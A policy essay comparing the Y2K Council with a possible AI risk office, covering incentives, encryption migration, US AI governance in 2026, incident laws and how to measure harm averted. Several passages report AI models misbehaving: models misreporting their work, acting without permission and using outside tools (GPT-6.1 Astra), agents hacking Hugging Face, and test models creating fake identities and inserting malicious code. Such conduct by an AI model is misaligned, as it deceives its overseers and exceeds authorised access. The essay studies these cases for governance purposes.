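System owners paid for most Year 2000 repairs, and their business partners had reasons to insist on them. Visa, for instance, prepared to fine banks up to £10,000 a month until their systems could handle the new dates, according to Thomas. The Council therefore did not need money for private repairs. With AI, Mengesha argues, the costs of caution fall on the companies that slow down or limit their products, while the benefits spread across society. Each company would rather its competitors slowed down instead. An AI office with only Koskinen's powers of persuasion would be asking companies to pay mainly for other people's safety.

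By 1998 hardly anyone was making money from two-digit years. Some suppliers profited from the repairs, which gave them a reason to exaggerate the danger. AI companies have a reason to understate the danger of AI, because they sell the abilities that create much of it. This difference matters because the council's sector working groups relied on trade associations to survey their own members. NERC's members wanted to keep the electricity on as much as the government did, whereas an AI trade association would be reporting on risks that its members earn money by taking. AI companies do share some interests with the public. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US government's AI testing centre more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

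The date problem also had no adversary. The forum post points out that once a bank had repaired its software, no new variant of the bug would appear and undo the work. The Council could therefore encourage companies to share details of every fault they found. AI can go wrong through deliberate misuse as well as by accident. Wilkinson and colleagues give the examples of small groups using it to develop pathogens, or combining faked videos of leaders with cyberattacks to topple a government. Publishing an unrepaired weakness could help such people, so an AI office would have to keep some findings within a closed group. This would make it harder to win public trust as Koskinen did, by releasing unfinished results.

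A final difference is that the Year 2000 work ended. A commenter on the forum post compared it with the responses to acid rain and ozone damage, in which companies made a one-time investment within a period of several years. The Council borrowed staff, drew on an emergency fund and persuaded agencies to postpone other computer projects, but it could not have kept up any of these measures for decades. AI developers keep releasing new models, and a safety check on one model is weak evidence about the next. An office for AI risk would need permanent staff and regular funding, and would have to keep a president's attention without a fixed deadline.

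### Where the Council's design fits best

The comparison fits the AI that organisations use better than the AI that companies are building. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, regards Y2K as a challenge "successfully met", but his lesson for AI is about everyday dependence on computers. In the 1990s even people who never used a computer relied on systems they could not see. AI is now entering finance, telecommunications, and oil and gas, all of which had a Council working group. A faulty AI system could send bad data from one company to its partners, just as a system with unrepaired dates could.

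Loeb, a historian, also shows that official standards helped spread the two-digit year. A 1968 federal standard specified six-digit dates, and a 1971 American national standard let users drop the century when it was implied. The same year, the computer scientist Robert Bemer published a warning that two-digit years called for "extreme caution". Loeb worries that organisations are again adopting money-saving methods that could cause trouble decades later.

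The Council's pairing of a federal agency with each industry would need little change for this kind of risk. The United States already has a similar arrangement in its Sector Risk Management Agencies, which, as Mengesha notes, bring together the owners and operators of essential services. The pairing would be much less useful for controlling a new model that could cause harm in many sectors at once.

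### Quantum-resistant encryption

Replacing today's encryption is a middle case. Much of the encryption that protects payments and logins relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. A powerful enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to calculate, could solve some of them, so organisations are meant to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist such attacks.

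The work of updating encryption looks much like Year 2000 repair. *AI Raises Specter of a Cryptographic Y2K* (Daly, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to find where they used encryption, update it and contain whatever they could not fix. Officials could count how many systems had completed each phase, as the Office of Management and Budget did for Year 2000 repairs.

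But nobody knows when the harm will start, so governments have set target dates. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to finish replacing vulnerable encryption by 2035. Experts used to think a quantum computer would need millions of qubits, its basic units, to break that encryption. In 2026 a team at the California Institute of Technology calculated that 10,000 to 20,000 could be enough, and IBM expects to have a machine of that size as early as 2029 or 2030. A code-breaking machine could therefore arrive years before the British target.

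Mark Horvath of Gartner told Daly that only about 15 per cent of the companies it works with were taking the threat seriously, had set money aside and had begun to act. How serious this is depends on the deadline. Very few organisations had started repairing dates nine years before 2000, so the companies are doing quite well if the target is 2035. If the danger arrives in 2030, they are closer to the position of federal agencies in 1996, when only nine of 24 had a plan. Managers can now choose whichever date makes them look better, which the fixed deadline of 2000 did not allow.

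The repair is also less certain than it was in 1998, when nobody had to worry that someone would discover a flaw in the four-digit year. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic found a theoretical attack on some of the new methods, using mathematics that AI had discovered. The attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which received the research on 16 November, advised organisations to keep moving to the new methods, because the old ones would be much easier to break.

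Horvath warned that a successful attack would require "a complete rethink" of basic parts of companies' computing. Daly compares the possible cost with Gartner's early Y2K forecast, which comes to as much as $1.1 trillion in today's money. Koskinen thought such forecasts were mostly guesses, so they are a poor guide to the cost of replacing encryption.

A body like the Council would suit much of this work, since it could list systems, organise industries and publish progress. It could not plan to close on a fixed date, because organisations may have to replace their encryption again.

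### Who answers for AI risk in late 2026

Responsibility for AI risk in the United States moved several times during 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to strengthen their cyber defences and work with companies on using AI securely (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order prioritises defending military, national security and civilian government systems.

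The order also set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models, the most capable ones. According to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, a group of the NSA, the government's cybersecurity agency and the Treasury would develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA would use to decide which new models qualified. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, a policy research organisation, concluded in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that the government's influence rested on "incentives and partnership rather than compulsion". Koskinen was in much the same position with private companies.

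On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as coordinator and head of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Five days earlier, Trump had ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to a second White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

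Clayton's position is at least as senior as Koskinen's. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and will consult AI companies, operators of essential services, consumers and religious groups. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds that the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary are members. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is also a member. The commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, so his membership could help Clayton as the SEC and the Federal Reserve helped Koskinen.

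It is less clear that AI risk has a single owner. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes Ferguson and Clayton as joint heads of the task force. Clayton also runs the intelligence agencies, so he can't give AI the "undivided attention" that GAO valued in the leaders of the Year 2000 work. In late November he was also due to take temporary charge of the White House cyber office, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

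His task force also has two aims, since Trump wants it to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. Koskinen never had to promote computers while warning people about them.

The government's testing centre is in a weaker position. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), belongs to the Commerce Department. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, would stand in for him. In November, ABC News found that the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

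The Commerce Secretary had already invited two White House officials, for science and cyber policy, to help manage the centre. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. Supporters told ABC News that closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics feared that officials might alter or soften its findings to please the industry. In 1998 GAO and the inspectors general could and did contradict the White House in public, which made Koskinen's figures more believable.

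The UK AI Security Institute tests models and does research but does not regulate companies. In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers.

| Body | Place in government | Power over companies | Resources and attention |
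|---|---|---|---|
| Council chair, 1998–2000 | Assistant to the President | Persuasion, with help from regulators | Tiny office, one problem |
| Super Intelligence Force | Reports to the President and chief of staff | None announced, but has a regulator as a member | Leader has other major jobs |
| CAISSI | Commerce Department | Voluntary testing | $10 million a year, acting head |
| UK AI Security Institute | Science and technology department | Voluntary testing | About $80 million a year |
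| EU AI Office | European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Permanent office |

The EU's AI Office has much more power over companies than Koskinen had, but its head is an official inside a Commission department and cannot call on national ministers the way a president's senior aide could call on Cabinet secretaries. Clayton has that kind of access, but so far he has nothing like Koskinen's quarterly figures to help him decide which agency or company to visit.

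### Whether a disaster has to come first

An AI office set up now would come after some harm but before a catastrophe. In September 2026, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would check compliance. The Council, too, was set up after smaller failures, such as the insurer's deleted licence records. But those failures all had the same cause and could be fixed in the same way, whereas one AI incident may reveal little about how to prevent the next.

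Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that such warnings will be enough. They argue that lasting systems of international rules "rarely emerge through foresight alone" and usually follow a major failure. They write that the Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to agreement on nuclear safety, and that the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new rules for banks. Governments strengthened their cyber authorities after the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017.

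The Council was a national body that lasted 26 months and made no binding rules, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center was just as temporary, so neither refutes this claim. People might also conclude from the report that governments never organise themselves before a disaster, which Y2K disproves. It suggests that governments that foresee a problem can organise a temporary effort more easily than a permanent institution, and AI probably needs a permanent institution.

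The Chatham House cases all begin with a crisis, so they can't show how often governments reach agreement without one. The treaty protecting the ozone layer is a partial counterexample. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals that damage the layer, after scientists had found a hole in it over Antarctica but before the hole had caused mass illness. As with the date problem, the damage was measurable and companies could switch to substitutes. AI lacks both advantages, and the United States and China each fear falling behind, so Wilkinson and colleagues may be right about AI even if they overstate the general rule.

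Their own findings still give governments a reason to act early. They conclude that responses to a crisis work best when institutions, experts and monitoring are already in place. They want AI safety institutes to have formal emergency powers, money to use them and agreed conditions for stepping in. Early preparation also mattered for the Council's Information Coordination Center, which depended on reporting partners that Koskinen had spent nearly two years recruiting.

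Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, operators of essential services and agencies would say in advance what they would do in particular emergencies. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. GAO wanted similar contingency plans from agencies in 1998. Companies may resist, because a written commitment limits what they can decide later. But the registry would not need a known date or a finished repair, so it avoids two of the main obstacles to copying the Council.

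## How an AI risk office could show that it prevented harm

When little goes wrong for years, a risk office may have prevented a disaster or may never have been needed. For the Year 2000 problem, evidence that could have shown which was true was easiest to collect around January 2000, but no government collected it. An AI risk office would have to decide what to record before it knew how things would turn out.

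### Quiet years and loud warnings

An office with nothing dramatic to report may lose its funding. Quiggin notes that organisations wound up Y2K programmes within months, although they had planned to run them for years. That was sensible because the date had passed, but a quiet year in AI is less reassuring, since the next model may be more dangerous than the last. Mengesha argues that without steady funding and specialist analysts, warning systems shrink to occasional check-ins that give no useful warning, and then look even less worth funding. Mengesha gives no figures for this, but the reasoning is plausible for any office whose best result is that nothing happens.

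New York has partly dealt with the problem. Its RAISE Act, a law on the most capable AI models, makes large developers pay a share of the state's cost of running the disclosure rules, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The charge should protect the staff who receive the companies' filings from some annual budget fights, but it would not necessarily pay for anyone to study whether the law had prevented any harm.

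An office that fears for its budget also has a motive to exaggerate. If it predicts a grave threat and nothing happens, it can claim credit for preventing it. Quiggin saw a subtler effect before 2000, when a few writers were predicting the end of civilisation. Officials who wanted to check every device could see themselves as moderate by comparison, and dismiss "fix on failure", or repairing devices only once they failed, as the opposite extreme. An AI office could make the same comparison, because there will usually be someone more alarmed than it is.

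Mengesha points out that false alarms damage an office's credibility and build pressure to relax its standards. Koskinen had unusual reasons to avoid exaggeration, because he thought panic was itself a danger and his Council was going to close in 2000 whatever happened. A permanent office would have more to gain from an alarming forecast.

### Forecasts with a date and a name

The easiest safeguard is a dated forecast of what will happen with and without a particular control. An office might write that it expects two to six serious incidents of a certain kind by the end of 2027 if developers do not adopt the control, and at most one if they do. It would give a copy to an outside auditor so that nobody could edit it later. The emergency plans in Mengesha's proposed registry would also be time-stamped. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) recommends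 that AI organisations copy financial institutions, which make one person responsible for tracking each type of risk. The person responsible for the risk being forecast could sign the forecast.

A series of such forecasts would show whether the office can anticipate problems. But if every developer adopts the control, nobody will observe what happens without it. The office should therefore also make forecasts about measures that it recommends and fails to get, because refusals offer the only direct check on its predictions of harm without action. Even these cases can mislead, because the developers who refuse a control may be the ones who need it least, which would make the office look more alarmist than it was.

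The office should also say in advance what would make it less worried. People had named 1 January and 9 September 1999 as dates when computers might fail. Quiggin complains that nobody changed their view of the Year 2000 problem when both dates passed without incident. An office's forecasts are not much of a test if it raises its estimate of the risk after bad news but never lowers it after good news.

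### Forty faults and one uncertain fraction

A second kind of record is a log of faults that testers found and developers fixed before release. Each entry would give the date, the fault, the repair and enough detail for others to reproduce the fault. Outsiders would judge how serious each fault was without seeing the office's rating, since the office benefits from high ratings. The total could still mislead, because testers can split one fault into several entries, and a rising count may reflect better testing rather than worse models.

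To estimate how much harm it averted, the office needs both the log and the chance that each logged fault would have caused harm. Suppose the office logs 40 serious faults in a year and outside reviewers can reproduce 30 of them. The office then runs staged tests, in which a faulty model works in a simulated company with simulated customers. The results suggest that one fault in ten would have caused harm if released, so the estimate is 30 × 1/10, or three harms averted. If the true rate is one in a hundred, the estimate should have been 0.3.

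The numbers in this example and the table are illustrative. The last column assumes that the faults are independent, so the chance of at least one harm in the second row is 1 − 0.9^30.

| Faults counted | Chance that each would cause harm | Expected harms averted | Chance that at least one was averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 logged | 1 in 10 | 4 | 99% |
| 30 reproduced | 1 in 10 | 3 | 96% |
| 30 reproduced | 1 in 100 | 0.3 | 26% |
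| 15, if developers would have caught the other half anyway | 1 in 10 | 1.5 | 79% |
| 15, if developers would have caught the other half anyway | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 14% |

The reviewers' work lowers the estimate of harms averted from four to three, and the uncertain fraction then lowers it to 0.3. An office with a budget of $10 million, about the size of CAISSI's, would spend roughly $3.3 million per harm averted in the second row and $33 million in the third. The office should therefore put more effort into measuring the fraction than into lengthening the log.

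More testing would help up to a point. If the office ran 20 staged releases and harm followed in two, the observed rate would be 10 per cent, but the usual 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1 to 32 per cent. For 30 faults, that means between 0.4 and 9.5 harms. Extra runs would narrow the range, but they would not correct a simulation that was harsher than real life, for example because it left out customers who would have reported the fault on the first day. The Y2K tests had a similar weakness, since they seldom showed how long a failure would have lasted.

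The last two rows concern how much credit the office can take. Even if a repair prevented harm, the office made no difference if the developer would have found the fault anyway. Developers also have several defences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes isolated environments for research, alignment tests, safeguards that block harmful use, and monitoring. If each of these would have stopped a fault on its own, the whole benefit can't be credited to any one of them. An office could estimate its own share by letting developers run their normal tests on some models first, then counting only the faults its own testers find afterwards.

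### Near misses and the incident laws

Some faults get past the tests. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because a safeguard worked or people were lucky. Near-miss reports would show which safeguards prevented harm and how often it was avoided only by luck. But the number of reports is a poor measure of danger, because it rises when reporting becomes easier and falls when staff fear blame.

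Outside evaluators have already produced something close to a near-miss list. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. Among other things, the models tried to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The institute's record is better evidence than a company's own account because the institute had no product to defend. It supplies the first half of the fault-log calculation by showing that the models would take such actions under test conditions, but it does not supply the second half, the chance of harm in ordinary use.

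American law collects much less about near misses than one might expect. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

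- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last can occur before any harm is done, and it does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. The theft of a model's weights would apparently not trigger a report if the thief had not yet used them. The threshold for "catastrophic" is also high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

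With definitions like these, California may receive very few reports in a normal year. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, and an empty summary would look the same whether the law was working or had never been necessary. The summary will be anonymous and combine all the developers, so readers will not be able to compare companies. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) reported that even state legislators may receive them with trade secrets blacked out. Some of this secrecy is justified, since an attacker could use a report to repeat the incident. But someone outside the government would need to see the full reports to judge what they showed.

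New York's rules take effect on 1 January 2027 and set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists nearly the same four kinds of incident as California's law, so most of the near misses that go unreported under California's law will go unreported in New York too. Reports may also arrive more than 72 hours after an incident. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the governor described the period as starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

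From 2028, Illinois will be the first state to require large developers to undergo independent audits every year, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised and fixed what it found. The Defense Department's inflated compliance figures showed why such checks are useful. AI Frontiers recommends pairing outside auditors with an independent team inside the company, because they have different skills and each may catch what the other misses. To judge what would have happened without the tests, an auditor would also need to examine a fault log. An AI risk office could ask Illinois's auditors to reproduce a random sample of the log's entries during their audits.

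### Comparing those who acted with those who did not

Comparing similar cases with and without a precaution gives a better idea of what would have happened without it. The two leading American developers seemed to offer such a comparison in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. An office might be tempted to compare the number of incidents at each company over the following year.

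The count would be hard to interpret because OpenAI had particular reasons to pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two. Its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that its coming model, Astra, might cross the company's own critical threshold for cyber capability. If OpenAI had more incidents than Anthropic afterwards, the pause might still have helped, because OpenAI may have been at greater risk to begin with. The British institute's list is also hard to interpret. Most of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody can turn these counts into rates without the number of test runs for each model.

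Comparing OpenAI before and after the pause would not settle the question either. OpenAI stopped certain training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs for longer, restarting one of them on 28 August. In the meantime it tightened isolation, expanded monitoring and changed its alignment training. Any improvement could have come from any or all of these changes, or from staff being more careful because the summer's events had embarrassed them.

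An office can avoid some of these problems by introducing a rule in stages, in an order chosen by lottery. It would then compare organisations already under the rule with those still waiting, in the same months, so that a new model or a wave of attacks would affect both groups. There are too few leading developers for this to work well on them, but it would suit the thousands of organisations that use AI, such as hospitals and banks. For instance, an office could require extra monitoring of AI agents in a third of hospitals each year and compare the rates of wrongly altered patient records.

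Governments have already staggered AI releases and the start dates of AI laws without learning much from it. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 gradually and approve access customer by customer. Because the request arose from security concerns, the first customers were probably the most trusted ones, and a lack of trouble among them would be little evidence about everyone else. The state laws also start in different years, but they apply to many of the same companies. A developer that improves its testing to satisfy California will sell the same model in Texas, much as Italian firms benefited from software corrections that Americans had made.

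Abolishing a safeguard can also provide evidence of what it did. Quiggin gives the example of the "devil's advocate", the Catholic official who collected evidence against candidates for sainthood. Pope John Paul II abolished the office in 1983 and then created more saints than all his predecessors since the sixteenth century combined. Quiggin takes this as a sign that the office had been an obstacle. It may have been, but a pope who wanted more saints could have both abolished the office and approved more candidates for that reason. Few people would want to test an AI safeguard by removing it.

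### The model OpenAI did not release

GPT-6.1 Astra is the most promising recent candidate for a prevented harm. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal had broken the story that day. Its article, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), reported that the company had been aiming for an October launch and that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services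 when that might be unsafe.

There are fair reasons to think that shelving it prevented harm. OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product, a significant loss for a company in a close race. The faults were specific, and the Hugging Face attack that summer had shown that agents that exceed their instructions can do damage outside the company. Before this decision, OpenAI had also described alignment tests that could block Astra and similar models from internal use.

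Outsiders still have to take a good deal on trust, because OpenAI ran the tests, set the bar and announced the result. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the announcement came a day before AI executives, under pressure to answer for their models, were due to meet President Trump. The meeting gave OpenAI a second reason to be seen holding back, though it does not show that the decision was for publicity. GPT-6.1 Astra would also have replaced a model that already had some of the same faults, and OpenAI could have withdrawn Astra after the first complaints. The harm averted is therefore only the extra damage that Astra would have done before someone stopped it, which might have been a serious breach or a few days of inconvenience for customers.

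An office could record the case as two entries in its fault log. Reviewers would run the same tests on GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessor to see whether they could reproduce the two declines, and then give both models the same simulated jobs. OpenAI would have to keep the shelved model and give the reviewers access. A thief might want a stored copy of an unsafe model, so the reviewers would probably have to work on OpenAI's premises or in a secure government laboratory.

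California's law doesn't require any of this. A developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it makes a new model available to others, so a model that never leaves the company needs no such summary. OpenAI's findings came from its own tests, so they probably did not count as a critical safety incident. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they assess from using models internally, normally every three months, but these are confidential. The public is therefore not entitled to any document about a model that a company holds back for safety. A rule requiring a short report on each withheld model, with its test results, would fill this gap. It would have to protect companies from embarrassment to some degree, or they might stop recording why they had withheld a model.

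### A paid sceptic and a closing date

Someone independent of the office should assemble this evidence. Governments could fund the evaluation when they create the office, before anyone knows whose side the result will favour. The evaluator would start collecting figures on incidents before the first rule took effect, because an evaluation begun after five years with few incidents would have no reliable baseline. It would also hold the sealed forecasts and publish a judgement that the office could not edit.

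Quiggin would give the evaluator a more combative role. He argues that where there is strong pressure to agree, institutions should pay someone to be sceptical, as the Church paid the devil's advocate and criminal courts make sure that even an obviously guilty defendant has a lawyer. He thought governments with official sceptics would probably still have overspent on the date problem, but by less. Someone whose job is to doubt every threat will sometimes doubt a real one, so the evaluator would need to publish its own dated forecasts and be scored in the same way as the office.

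If the office closed automatically after, say, six years unless legislators renewed it, they would have to read its results, and its staff would have to show what they had found. Automatic closure could also do harm, because legislators might end the office during a lull, just before it was needed, or renew it without question after a scandal. They could reduce this danger by deciding at the start which results would count for and against renewal. California has a more modest review, in which its Department of Technology must consider every year from 2027 whether the definitions of frontier models and developers in the state's frontier AI law are out of date. That will help to keep the right companies covered, but the department does not have to ask whether the law has prevented any harm.

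### Harms that no record could measure

These methods work best for harms that happen fairly often and people can recover from, such as data breaches, fraud, wrongly deleted files and faulty medical advice. They can't show whether an office prevented an AI-assisted pandemic, a war started by a machine's mistake, or a permanent loss of control over an AI system.

A record without catastrophes is weak evidence that an office prevented harm, partly because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and an office cuts this to 0.5 per cent. That would be a great achievement, but it would raise the chance of a decade without a catastrophe only from about 90 to 95 per cent. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the office had halved the risk or had done nothing would, after such a decade, raise the probability that it had helped from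 50 to 51 per cent.

An AI risk office could not estimate how much harm it had prevented from a fault log alone. Testers could count how often a model gave useful help with making a pathogen, and show that a repair had stopped it. They would also need to know the chance that somebody would have used that help to kill thousands of people. One expert might say one in a thousand and another one in a million, and testers could not use staged tests to determine who was right. The log would also omit attackers who never tried because they expected the safeguards to hold.

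Comparison groups and staggered rules do not work for irreversible harms. If a developer outside the rule permanently lost control of an AI system, the harm could spread beyond the comparison group, and there might be no later chance to apply what the comparison showed. An office can still show that particular safeguards withstand attacks, and that it catches smaller failures that might lead to a large one. Its estimate of how many catastrophes it has averted would remain a judgement, which it should publish separately from the harms it can count.
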